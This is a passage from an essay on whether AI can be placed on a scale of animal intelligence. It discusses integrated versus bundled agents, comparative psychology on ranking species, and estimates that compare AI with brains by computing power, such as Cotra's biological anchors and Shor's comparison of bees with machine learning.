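*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also describes a drift from the middle design towards the integrated one. When developers use reinforcement learning on long tasks with many tool calls, the model learns when to use a tool, when to stop and how to recover, which rules in the scaffold used to determine. Companies may also increasingly sell a model and its scaffold as one product, which would hide the boundary from users without removing it.

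Abilities that improve separately may not start working together by themselves, but training on whole tasks improves both the abilities and how they work together. The drift toward this kind of training weakens the components argument. It is less clear whether AI needs to become fully integrated. The paper does not claim that agents must become more like brains, and it leaves open whether keeping memory and control outside the model limits what an agent can do.

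### One network, many tasks

The most direct reply to the components argument is that today's leading AI models no longer improve one ability at a time. A single network can now handle text, images, code and tool use, and because these abilities share the same weights, training on one can affect the others. The argument's premise was a fair description of AI when vision, speech and game playing each had their own programs.

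Sharing weights across tasks does not guarantee much integration. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that used the same weights for about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It trained mostly by imitating recorded examples.

One critic, in an online discussion at the time, saw little progress in putting many tasks into one agent if it then did most of them worse and gained no new ability. The critic would have been more interested in something that specialised systems probably could not do, such as a robot carrying out what a person indicates by drawing an arrow on a picture. That requires a system to use its understanding of images to control an arm.

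The same critic expected single networks to overtake assembled systems on any given task once there was enough data and computing power, while people kept assembling parts for tasks that were still too hard for one network. This prediction has held up fairly well. Some robots now use one network to turn camera images into movement, but software agents still depend on scaffolds for long and complicated jobs.

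Someone else asked whether a project that had connected several specialised models a few weeks before Gato was therefore the better example of progress. The question is reasonable because an agent may need only ordinary software to join its parts. A language model can write a short program and have a computer run it, which is more reliable than doing the calculation itself. *Learning on the Job* also used ordinary software to connect its external memory.

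For matching an animal's behaviour, a join between two abilities should only need to pass information from one to the other when it is needed, whether the join is made of neurons, weights or code. Software joins probably do well in office work, where most of the information is already text and the task can wait for the next step. They look less promising for a drone in a gusty field, where the useful signals are fast and numerous and nobody has listed them all in advance.

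Brains have specialised regions too, so having parts cannot disqualify a machine, but the brain's parts are not the ones an engineer would choose. Brooks and Stein describe a patient with brain damage who could talk about a dolphin's habitat, training and role in the US military when he saw a picture of one. When asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was "either a fish or a bird". Other patients could not move their fingers at will in simple tasks but could still thread a needle or play the piano.

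The dolphin patient also shows how much the links between the parts matter. He still had the knowledge but could no longer retrieve it when asked in words.

### Telling integration from bundling

A bundle of separate abilities can look like an integrated agent, especially when a person is helping. Brooks describes how his team filmed the robot Cog with Cynthia Ferrell, a graduate student who had been its main designer. On the tape, they took turns picking up a whiteboard eraser and putting it down. Nobody had programmed Cog to take turns. Ferrell had supplied the turn-taking without noticing, much as a mother does with a small child. A fairer test would have replaced her with a partner that followed a fixed script. Tests of software agents need the same precaution, because a patient user can supply much of the memory and planning in a long conversation.

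Kismet, a later robot from the same laboratory, had at least one real link between its parts. Brooks (2002) explains in *Flesh and Machines* that the robot had an internal value called loneliness, which fell when it detected a human face. When the value was high, the vision system gave skin colours more weight than the bright colours of toys, so the robot tended to look at people. At very high levels, it would not look at a toy even when nothing else was in view. An internal need was changing what the robot attended to, as needs do in animals. But engineers had written this link by hand, so it is not evidence that Kismet could form others.

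Transfer between tasks is better evidence. An experimenter could train one agent on two activities and another on only one of them, giving both equal practice at the shared activity. If the first agent does better at the shared activity, something has carried over from the other one. DeepMind ran a similar experiment with Gato, leaving a few tasks out of its training and teaching it those tasks afterwards. The broad training helped with some of the new tasks, but not with the Atari game Boxing. One could test the bee drone by letting it discover a landmark while escaping from a fake bird, then checking whether it uses that landmark on its way home from the flowers.

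An experimenter can also deliberately disrupt the connection between two parts. If the drone's navigation program stops receiving wind readings from the flight controller, the drone should get worse at flying home but still recognise flowers as well as before. If nothing gets worse, the two programs were not working together, even though they ran on the same drone. *I2Bot*, a simulated desert ant, makes this kind of experiment easier because researchers can fit their own control programs into its body and run them in a loop of sensing and movement. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to rearrange the memory file or reword the tool descriptions without changing their content. A robust agent should behave much as before.

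*After 150 years of watching* proposes a thought experiment that separates the quality of the parts from their use. A robot version of the scrub jay, a bird that hides food, has perfect vision and perfect skill at handling objects. Its only rule is to hide the food again somewhere else if another bird was watching. The robot then joins a flock of real jays. Since its eyes and beak are perfect by assumption, any failure must come from the way it uses them. Even if it eventually did as well as the living birds, it might have needed far more experience to get there, which would also be a shortcoming.

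These tests are easiest to run on systems whose training is known. A language model trained on much of the internet may manage what looks like a new combination of skills because someone described that combination online. To show transfer in such a model, a researcher has to find or invent a combination that nobody has written about.

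## Why is there no single scale of animal intelligence?

Anyone who says that AI has passed the mouse but not the cat assumes that cats stand above mice on some scale of intelligence. Comparative psychologists, who study the mental abilities of different species, have argued for over a century about whether such a scale exists. They have found some rough regularities, but the ranking of species tends to change with the test.

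### Macphail's challenge

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail suggested that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. Under this "null hypothesis", a goldfish would be as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and there would be no differences to rank.

Macphail's case depends on *contextual variables*, influences on a test score other than intelligence. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had raised the problem in 1965, when discussing why fish did not get better at a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Perhaps fish cannot learn to switch faster, but perhaps the signals were hard to see, the response was awkward, or the fish weren't hungry enough. Macphail thought contextual variables could explain every reported gap between species.

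Most of Macphail's colleagues disagreed. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall a reply that called his hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". However, later research on pigeons gave him some support.

*Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews experiments in which an animal sees a sample picture, then earns food by choosing the same picture from a pair. An animal that understands "same" should be able to do this with new pictures. Chimpanzees and monkeys could, but early studies found little sign that pigeons could. On that evidence, one might have ranked pigeons well below monkeys.

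But the pigeons may have been memorising the layouts. Two pictures make only four layouts, because each can be the sample and the match can be on the left or the right. Three pictures make twelve, because each sample can also appear with either of two wrong answers. When experimenters trained pigeons with three pictures, and made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, the birds transferred the rule to a new colour and a new shape as well as monkeys did. Like the monkeys, they failed when both new pictures were shapes.

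Colombo and Scarf conclude that these species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the test, not in kind. Even that is a substantial difference, since a monkey that learns "same" from two pictures has arguably grasped the idea more easily than a pigeon that needs three pictures and many pecks. Other differences are harder to attribute to the test. *Arthropod Intelligence?* reports that primates, but not pigeons, learn a category faster when it depends on a single visual feature. In *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) argue from recent work on birds that intelligence does vary between species.

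Macphail acknowledged that nobody could list all the contextual variables, let alone rule them out. This weakens his hypothesis by making it almost impossible to refute, but it is also a good reason to distrust any ranking based on a single test.

### The same tests for 36 species

In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) gave 567 mammals and birds from 36 species the same two tasks, which require an animal to hold back an impulse. Earlier researchers had rarely given many species the same tests.

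In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in the same container three times, then watches the experimenter move the food to a different one. It fails if it searches the old container.

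Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53 across the 23 species that tried both. The best predictor was absolute brain volume, which explained at most 60% of the variation. Brain volume relative to body size explained only 3% of the variation in the species' average scores. These results suggest a scale, but the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain, came last on the A-not-B task.

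*Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on A-not-B. The comparison included only three species of bird and one rodent, so it does not prove that birds and rodents lack the ability. But it suggests that the ranking of species below the monkeys on this task was largely noise.

The cylinder task also has problems. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, great tits, whose brains have about a thousandth of the volume of a chimpanzee's, succeeded in 80% of trials. In *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018) showed how much the tube itself matters by testing eight pet cats on four tubes and comparing the results with scores from 40 species.

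| Tube | Cats' success | Standing among the species |
|---|---|---|
| Large, glass | 98.75% | Behind only chimpanzees, orangutans and ravens |
| Large, plastic | 97.5% | About the same |
| Small, glass | 83.75% | Tenth |
| Small, plastic | 73.75% | Well outside the top ten, below dogs and macaques |

Whether cats rank with the great apes or below dogs can depend on the width of the tube used to test them. Cats could put their heads into a large tube and take the food with their mouths, but had to use a paw in a small one. Practice does not explain the difference, because the first and last tubes the cats tried were both large.

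*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviewed 143 papers and concluded that such tests often lack validity and reliability. It also distinguishes holding back a movement from self-control proper, which means giving up something now for something better. Parrots are good at waiting for a better reward, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether their results on the cylinder task reflect a weakness in the birds or a flaw in the test.

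### Is there a general factor?

Despite these problems, species could still be ranked if those that did well on one kind of test usually did well on others. Individual scores would be unreliable, but an average over many tests would still indicate general ability. People who do well on one cognitive test do tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, known as *g* or general intelligence, explains about 40% of the variation in their scores across different tests.

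Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked for the same pattern across 62 primate species. They collected published reports of five behaviours: inventing solutions, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving. They corrected for differences in how much scientists had studied each species, then calculated the weighted sum of the five behaviours that captured the most variation between species.

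Each behaviour's correlation with this sum, called its loading, ranged from 0.74 for deception to 0.88 for tool use. Squaring a loading gives the share of that behaviour's variation that the sum explains. The five squares average 0.65, so the sum explains about 65% of the variation overall. Apes had the highest scores on average, and scores also rose with performance in laboratory learning tests. This is good evidence for a rough scale among primates, at least for these five behaviours.

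The evidence looks weaker in the wider literature. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities and found an average of only 0.185. A correlation that low means one ability explains about 3% of the variation in another. Both results can be right, because Reader and colleagues compared species, while most test batteries compare individuals within a species.

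Results within species are mixed too. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which one factor explained 38–43% of the variation between mice across five learning tasks. Explaining the variation between song sparrows took two factors. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* summarises critics' objections that the choice of tasks affects the result, and that a common factor may appear simply because every task uses the same kind of learning, such as linking a signal to food.

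Even a well-established general factor, or *g*, would not give AI a place on the scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* describes how scores vary together in a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. Primates that often use tools also tend to invent and deceive. We cannot infer the same about a machine that uses tools, because researchers found the pattern in a population that does not include machines.

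### Which order would AI follow?

People often rank animals by comparing them with children of different ages. The psychologist Stanley Coren estimates that the average dog has the mental age of a child of two and a half, based on abilities such as vocabulary and counting. Live Science's *Are cats and dogs smarter than babies?* contrasts his view with that of Jennifer Vonk, another psychologist, who avoids such comparisons because "other species are not just developmentally delayed humans". Vonk has the better argument if the aim is to rank whole animals, because a mental age based on skills like counting leaves out abilities such as herding sheep, which no toddler can do.

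AI is no more likely than a non-human animal to acquire abilities in the order that humans do. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a progression in which AI would pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to doing Nobel-level research. He did not expect this to happen and considered other orders.

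AI might master the hardest intellectual tasks that insects can do, then those of mice, then monkeys, then humans. In that case, there might be few signs of AI doing science until it was very close to human level. Or it might learn to do anything a person can do in one second, then anything that takes ten seconds, and so on. It might also follow neither order. Karnofsky's example was that computers played chess better than any human by 1997, long before they could reliably tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A well-known public competition to build a program that could tell them apart began only in 2013.

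The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that AI advances in order from insect to human intelligence, since AI produced them without first matching a cat. Ranking tasks by how long they take people may work for jobs done on a computer, but it works poorly once robots are included, because it places picking up a wet glass, which takes about a second, far below proving a theorem, which may take years.

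This pattern is known as *Moravec's paradox*, after Hans Moravec, who compared the machines of the 1980s with insects. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while tasks that people find hard, such as chess, are often much easier for computers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) explains the paradox by evolution. Natural selection honed the abilities people needed to survive, so these abilities feel effortless however much computation they take. People never needed chess to survive, so they are bad at it and think it is hard.

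The paradox is a useful warning, but it doesn't give a reliable order of difficulty either. Telling one animal from another by sight is an ancient skill, yet neural networks learned to do it well once they had enough labelled pictures. The amount of suitable training data probably matters as well as the age of the skill.

### Matching the test to the subject

Even without a general ranking, comparing a cat with an AI on one task requires that both face the same problem in some meaningful sense, and they differ in more ways than a cat and a dog do.

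A kitten and a language model start with different knowledge. The kitten inherits a body and brain that evolution has shaped for hunting, much as Karpathy's newborn zebra inherits the ability to run. The model starts with whatever was in its training data. An experimenter who describes the A-not-B task to it in words may be giving it an experiment whose correct answer was in that data. The experimenter can invent a new task for the model but cannot remove what the kitten inherited, and there is no agreed way to compare millions of years of evolution with trillions of words of text.

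Animals differ just as much in motivation. Vonk suggests that cats may not care about doing well on intelligence tests. Behaviourists used to keep animals half starved so that they would work for food, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, though well-treated animals are more likely to do something interesting. A program trained by reinforcement learning never gets full, and it keeps pursuing its reward for as long as someone runs it. If a cat walks away from a puzzle, its score should perhaps not count as evidence of how well it solves puzzles. But walking away is relevant to judging how well the cat manages its time and energy.

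An animal can fail a test of an ability it has because the test doesn't suit its body or senses. Gibbons seemed unable to use tools when experimenters laid the tools on the ground, because their hands are suited to swinging from branches and are poor at picking things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them without trouble. Elephants at first failed to recognise themselves in mirrors that were too small for them. With AI, a test can easily make the opposite error and overestimate ability. A program that receives the food's position as a pair of coordinates has not had to find the food by sight or smell, as the cat did.

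How a task is presented also matters for systems without bodies. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of language models that failed at sums with large numbers. These models read text in chunks called tokens rather than digit by digit, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. The tokens can line up badly in a sum such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. Grouping the digits from right to left greatly improved the models' arithmetic. Similarly, GPT-3, an early language model, often failed at word problems until someone added "Let's think step by step" to the question, which led it to write out its working.

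An animal may therefore fail a test of an ability it has. In one test of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects, the experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later researchers found that dogs were following the container instead of the treat, and other tests suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

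Experimenters can't keep adjusting a test forever, and adjusting it for only one subject makes the comparison unfair. If pigeons get a third picture and 20 pecks, a language model should get a few attempts at a better prompt. Researchers should report how many adjustments each subject received, because an ability that appears only after fifty attempts is less useful than one that appears on the first.

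### Clever Hans

The opposite mistake is to see an ability that is not there. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans amazed crowds by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner seems to have sincerely believed that Hans could do arithmetic. An investigation found that Hans could not add but was very good at picking up cues that his questioners unintentionally gave with their faces and bodies.

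Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in image recognition. Neural networks matched or beat people at naming objects in photographs, but their accuracy could collapse after changes that no person would notice. Many had relied on surface features such as texture. Their high scores did not show that they recognised objects the way people do.

This error is especially tempting with chatbots, because developers train them to respond well to what users want. The Asterisk essay quotes two enthusiasts who warn that a user's beliefs about a model influence everything the user writes to it, and therefore its replies. A user who thinks the model is simple may get simple answers. One safeguard is to have someone who does not know the right answer ask the questions, or to use a fixed script, which would also have exposed the false turn-taking of the robot Cog.

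Psychologists overreacted to cases like Clever Hans. For much of the twentieth century, behaviourists refused to discuss animal minds and mostly studied simple acts such as pressing a lever for food. Many scientists thought that only humans used tools, until Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks in 1960. Some critics of AI have repeated this mistake. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that programs like ChatGPT might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". He could have tested this in a minute, and readers who did found that ChatGPT understood the sentence.

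### A profile instead of a level

Colombo and Scarf think that comparing specific, measurable abilities works better than comparing "intelligence". For AI, this would mean separate scores for abilities such as finding a route, remembering where food is, resisting an impulse and learning from one bad experience. Separate scores can show that a system is excellent at chess but very poor at climbing stairs, whereas a single score would average the two and describe neither accurately.

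A profile of separate scores is better than a single scale, but someone must still choose which abilities to include. The choice would favour language models if language researchers made it, and cats if cat researchers did. An animal's behavioural repertoire is a less arbitrary starting point because it consists of what the animal does. Each score would still have to account for motivation, senses and the form of the task.

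A list of separate scores also doesn't show how the abilities work together, and several programs could combine to produce the same scores as a single system. Researchers can address both problems by including tasks that need several abilities at once, such as fetching food under threat, and by recording whether one system earned all the scores.

### Speed of learning instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, would drop fixed lists of skills. They argue that "general" intelligence is a poor goal because not even humans have it. People are good at the things that mattered in their evolution and can't see how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

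They propose replacing generality with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to beat humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They think testing skills one by one would never end, because the number of possible skills has no limit.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides seem partly right. Knowing what a brain could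 do with endless time doesn't help much in comparing it with a cat or a machine, but people can still learn a much wider range of things than either can now.

Speed of learning would in one respect suit comparisons between animals and machines, because both can attempt a task that is new to them. But it is hard to choose the unit. The labyrinth mice needed very few rewards, but they made a great many navigation decisions along the way. A simulated agent might need a million decisions and finish in a minute, which would make it much slower than the mice if measured in decisions and much faster if measured in time.

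Prior knowledge also affects speed. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles will learn the next one quickly. The AI researcher François Chollet tries to allow for this by judging how efficiently a system learns, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Goldfeder and colleagues consider his definition the closest to their own, but they measure only speed. They also leave "useful" undefined, so a tester would still need to choose a sample of tasks, but could keep replacing old tasks with new ones.

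Their proposal is least helpful for judging a whole animal. They favour specialists over a single all-round system, and do not want the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry. Where a job needs several specialists, engineers would design the coordination between them. That may well be the best way to build useful products, but a set of specialists could learn every new task quickly and still be unable to choose between eating and fleeing, unless an engineer had foreseen the choice.

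## Can brain size and computing power place AI among the animals?

Because tests of behaviour give no single ranking of animals, some researchers have tried ranking minds by computing power instead. They estimate how much computation an animal's brain does, find an AI that uses about as much, and expect the two to have similar abilities. They can use this method to compare anything from a worm to a chatbot without first agreeing on a test.

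Using brain size and computing power to place AI among the animals assumes that brain activity converts into computer operations at a known rate, and that equal amounts of computation produce roughly equal ability, whatever the program. The second assumption looks doubtful even among animals, since the large-brained elephant did badly on one of MacLean and colleagues' tests.

### Moravec's graph

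Hans Moravec used a graph of computing power to compare the machines of the 1980s with insects. He explained the reasoning behind a later version of the graph in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998).

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

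The same conversion gives each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, so a housefly with 100,000 neurons gets 100 MIPS. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* uses a similar calculation to get about 50,000 MIPS for a rat. The essay rightly calls the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation", because the rest of the brain may do much more or much less computation per gram than the retina.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the human brain's computing power. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS for playing chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak. Chess programs on phones now play better than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions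 a second, so the computation needed for a given skill also depends on the program.

According to its caption in Moravec's 1998 book *Robot*, the graph rates each animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. A computer level with the housefly could therefore imitate a housefly if someone wrote the right program. Without that program, the computer's position on the graph doesn't show what it can do.

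Even as a comparison of hardware, "insect-level" was an overstatement. In a summary of the same chapter, Moravec wrote that AI had been stuck for decades at "insect brainpower of 1 MIPS". By his own conversion, 1 MIPS is equivalent to about a thousand neurons, or a hundredth of the number in a housefly.

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He was about right, since a high-end gaming graphics card can now do around a hundred trillion simple operations a second. But the card still needs a program, which faster hardware alone does not provide. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress in a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers?

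### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed the idea into a forecast. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when people would build "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She based her estimates on several biological quantities, which she called anchors. One was the computation done by a human brain, and another was the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history.

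Each anchor gave an estimate of how many FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, it would take to train such an AI. Cotra then projected when developers would have enough computation, as they spent more, chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved the other 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low. Her median date was about 2050.

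The method needs a conversion rate between brains and machine-learning models. Cotra estimated that artificial systems were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in *Open Thread 422* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, later objected that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

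Comparing a real animal with a real model on similar tasks would be better evidence. Cotra suggested one such comparison, claiming that computer vision models were about as capable as bees on visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation.

### Bees in a maze

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this claim in *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (Shor, 2021). She chose *few-shot image classification*, the task of sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. She chose it mainly because researchers had studied it in both bees and machines. It also tests whether a system can learn something new quickly, although a bee may inherit some relevant knowledge.

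For the bees, Shor used a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A honeybee flew into a three-chamber maze and saw a sample picture in the first chamber. From the second, it could see four pictures through a transparent wall, on the far side of the third. Each picture had a tube beside it, but only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. The first tube the bee landed on counted as its choice.

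Training took three days, with about 80 rewarded visits per bee. During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. The experimenters then tested the bees with new pictures, where the correct one matched the sample only by category: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

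This is impressive because nobody had trained the bees to match by category. The experimenters kept moving the correct picture so that the bees could not memorise its position. They also ran a control in which all four pictures matched the sample, which showed that the bees were not smelling the sugar. The bees got rewards during the tests, so they may have learned a little, but the experimenters kept each bout to two visits per bee to limit this.

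Bees can probably sort pictures better than their 60% score suggests. They did no better when the correct picture was identical to the sample, which suggests they had trouble seeing the pictures. Shor estimated that each picture looked to a bee like an image of 20 by 20 pixels. In a later experiment, *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*, bumblebees could fly as close to the patterns as they liked. They learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign with at least 92% accuracy. That task was much easier, with two simple patterns instead of four photographs, but the result fits Shor's explanation.

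Shor compared the bees with a 2019 image model by Lee and colleagues. It sorted images of 32 by 32 pixels into five categories after one example of each, and got 72.8% right. A choice among five is harder than a choice among four, so she used a simple mathematical model to convert the bees' 60% into about 55% on a five-way task. The image model did better, although the bees may have had harder pictures, since the two kinds of flower looked alike. Other image models scored up to about 90%, but Shor picked this one because its score was closest to the bees'.

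### Counting the operations

The image model's computation is fairly easy to estimate. Shor took a published figure for a similar network, 5 × 10⁸ FLOP per image, and scaled it down to about 2 × 10⁷ to account for the model's shallower network and smaller images.

Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so Shor asked how much computation it would take to simulate a bee's brain well enough to reproduce its performance. She followed a method that Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had used for the human brain. It adds the computation needed to pass signals across synapses, the connections between neurons, to the computation needed to determine when each neuron should fire.

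A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Shor assumed that each synapse passes a signal 0.3 times a second and that each signal takes 10 FLOP, which gives 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s (FLOP per second). She also assumed that computing whether each neuron fires requires 10,000 FLOP/s, which adds 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Shor counted only a third of the bee brain's computation towards the picture task, because the mushroom bodies contain about a third of the bee's neurons and, as she understood it, handle much of its learning and visual processing. She guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. On these assumptions, one choice requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the image model uses.

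### How solid is the factor of a thousand?

Shor took her inputs from the middle of Carlsmith's ranges. The table shows the results of setting all those inputs to the bottom or the top of their ranges instead. The bee's share of brain, its five seconds and the image model's 20 million FLOP stay the same.

| | Lowest inputs | Shor's inputs | Highest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
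| FLOP per signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Whole bee brain, FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| One choice, FLOP | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| Bee's computation relative to the image model's | about 17 times | about 1,000 times | about 90,000 times |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, so the extremes are less plausible than the middle. But these ranges describe human neurons. Shor assumed that bee neurons are similar, and said she was very unsure about this.

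The estimates held fixed in the table are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a choice took. Shor worked out that a visit lasted at most about 30 seconds and assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that the choice itself took five seconds. If bees decide in half a second, the middle ratio falls from 1,000 to 100, and the lowest to less than 2.

The share of the brain used for a task is just as hard to estimate. Carlsmith guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex to classify images. Applying those percentages to the mushroom bodies would reduce Shor's ratio to between 3 and 100. Better biological evidence may eventually settle the matter, but *A neuromorphic model of active vision* says it is still unclear how bees recognise complex patterns with such blurry vision and so few neurons.

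Bees can also use their bodies to reduce the computation their brains must do. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed bees on a test that seemed to require the concepts "above" and "below". The bees flew in a stereotyped way and inspected the parts of each pattern in sequence, which made the problem much simpler. A count of operations in the brain doesn't include what these movements contribute.

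Engineers could also change the image model's figure. One reader of Shor's study pointed out that storing a network's numbers less precisely, or skipping connections that hardly matter, can cut its computation at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Another noted that she had counted only the computation needed to run the model, when most of the computation goes into training it.

### The rest of the bee

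The main objection is that the bee's brain does much more than the image model. Lee's network only classifies small pictures. The bee also flies, navigates, finds food and communicates with its nestmates, so an artificial bee built from separate parts would need several programs working together. Shor thought this difference was probably the biggest bias against bees in her comparison, but did not know how to correct for it.

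Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a correction in the comments, arguing that an organism that evolved to do many things should be less efficient at any one of them than a program built for that task alone. Even the bee's visual system also has to detect movement and judge distance. Bees might also recognise unusual pictures, such as stylised drawings, that would defeat the network. And a bee may sometimes know the right answer but want to do something else, so a bee that could classify with 90% accuracy might land on the right tube only 60% of the time.

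Shah roughly guessed that these points should reduce the ratio by a factor of about 50, from 1,000 to 20. He did not derive this factor from any measurement, but the correction seems to be in the right direction. But it still counts the rest of the bee as overhead on a picture-sorting task. No adjustment to the ratio can show whether AI matches a whole bee, because that comparison has to include the rest of the bee.

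The comparison also leaves out how much experience the bees and the models needed to learn. Shor thought bees learned new tasks from far fewer examples than the models. A system can use little computation per picture and still learn inefficiently because it needs many more pictures.

### What the bees did to the forecast

Shor then applied her ratio to the human brain, which Carlsmith had estimated does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If artificial systems need a thousandth of the computing power that brains need, a transformative AI should run on 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate had been 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

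Putting the lower numbers into Cotra's model moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor did not fully trust this result and suggested 2045 instead. Shah also arrived at roughly 2045, using his factor of 20.

It is odd for one experiment on bees to move a forecast about human-level technology by fifteen years, especially when the ratio could be 17 or 90,000. Shor nevertheless thought the study somewhat supported the biological anchors method, because a thousandfold gap was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. This support is weak, because the method could hardly have failed if a thousandfold gap counts as rough agreement.

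Applying a ratio from bees to people is also a problem. Tom Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements to algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique saves only about 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the advantage of artificial systems over brains also changes with size, a ratio from bees may be badly wrong for people, or even for cats.

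Later evidence did point to earlier dates, but for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, finds that Cotra's biggest error was about algorithms. She had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition. They became about 200% more efficient each year, so the same amount of computation went three times as far as it had the year before. Correcting this error and a few smaller ones in a later version of the model gives a date around 2030.

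Alexander considers this a partial success for Cotra, since her picture of steady progress driven by computation held up well. But the error is a serious problem for comparing AI with animals. At a threefold improvement each year, training a model to a given level takes about a 240th of the original computation after five years. A 2020 comparison between bees and image models would soon be out of date, even if it had been exact at the time.

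### Does matching a visual cortex mean matching a cat?

In 2022 the AI researcher Jacob Cannell went further than Shor and claimed that AI had already reached the level of various animals, including cats. One of his examples was VPT, an OpenAI program that learned to play the video game Minecraft by imitating people and then improved through reinforcement learning. It learned to make diamond tools, which requires a long sequence of steps.

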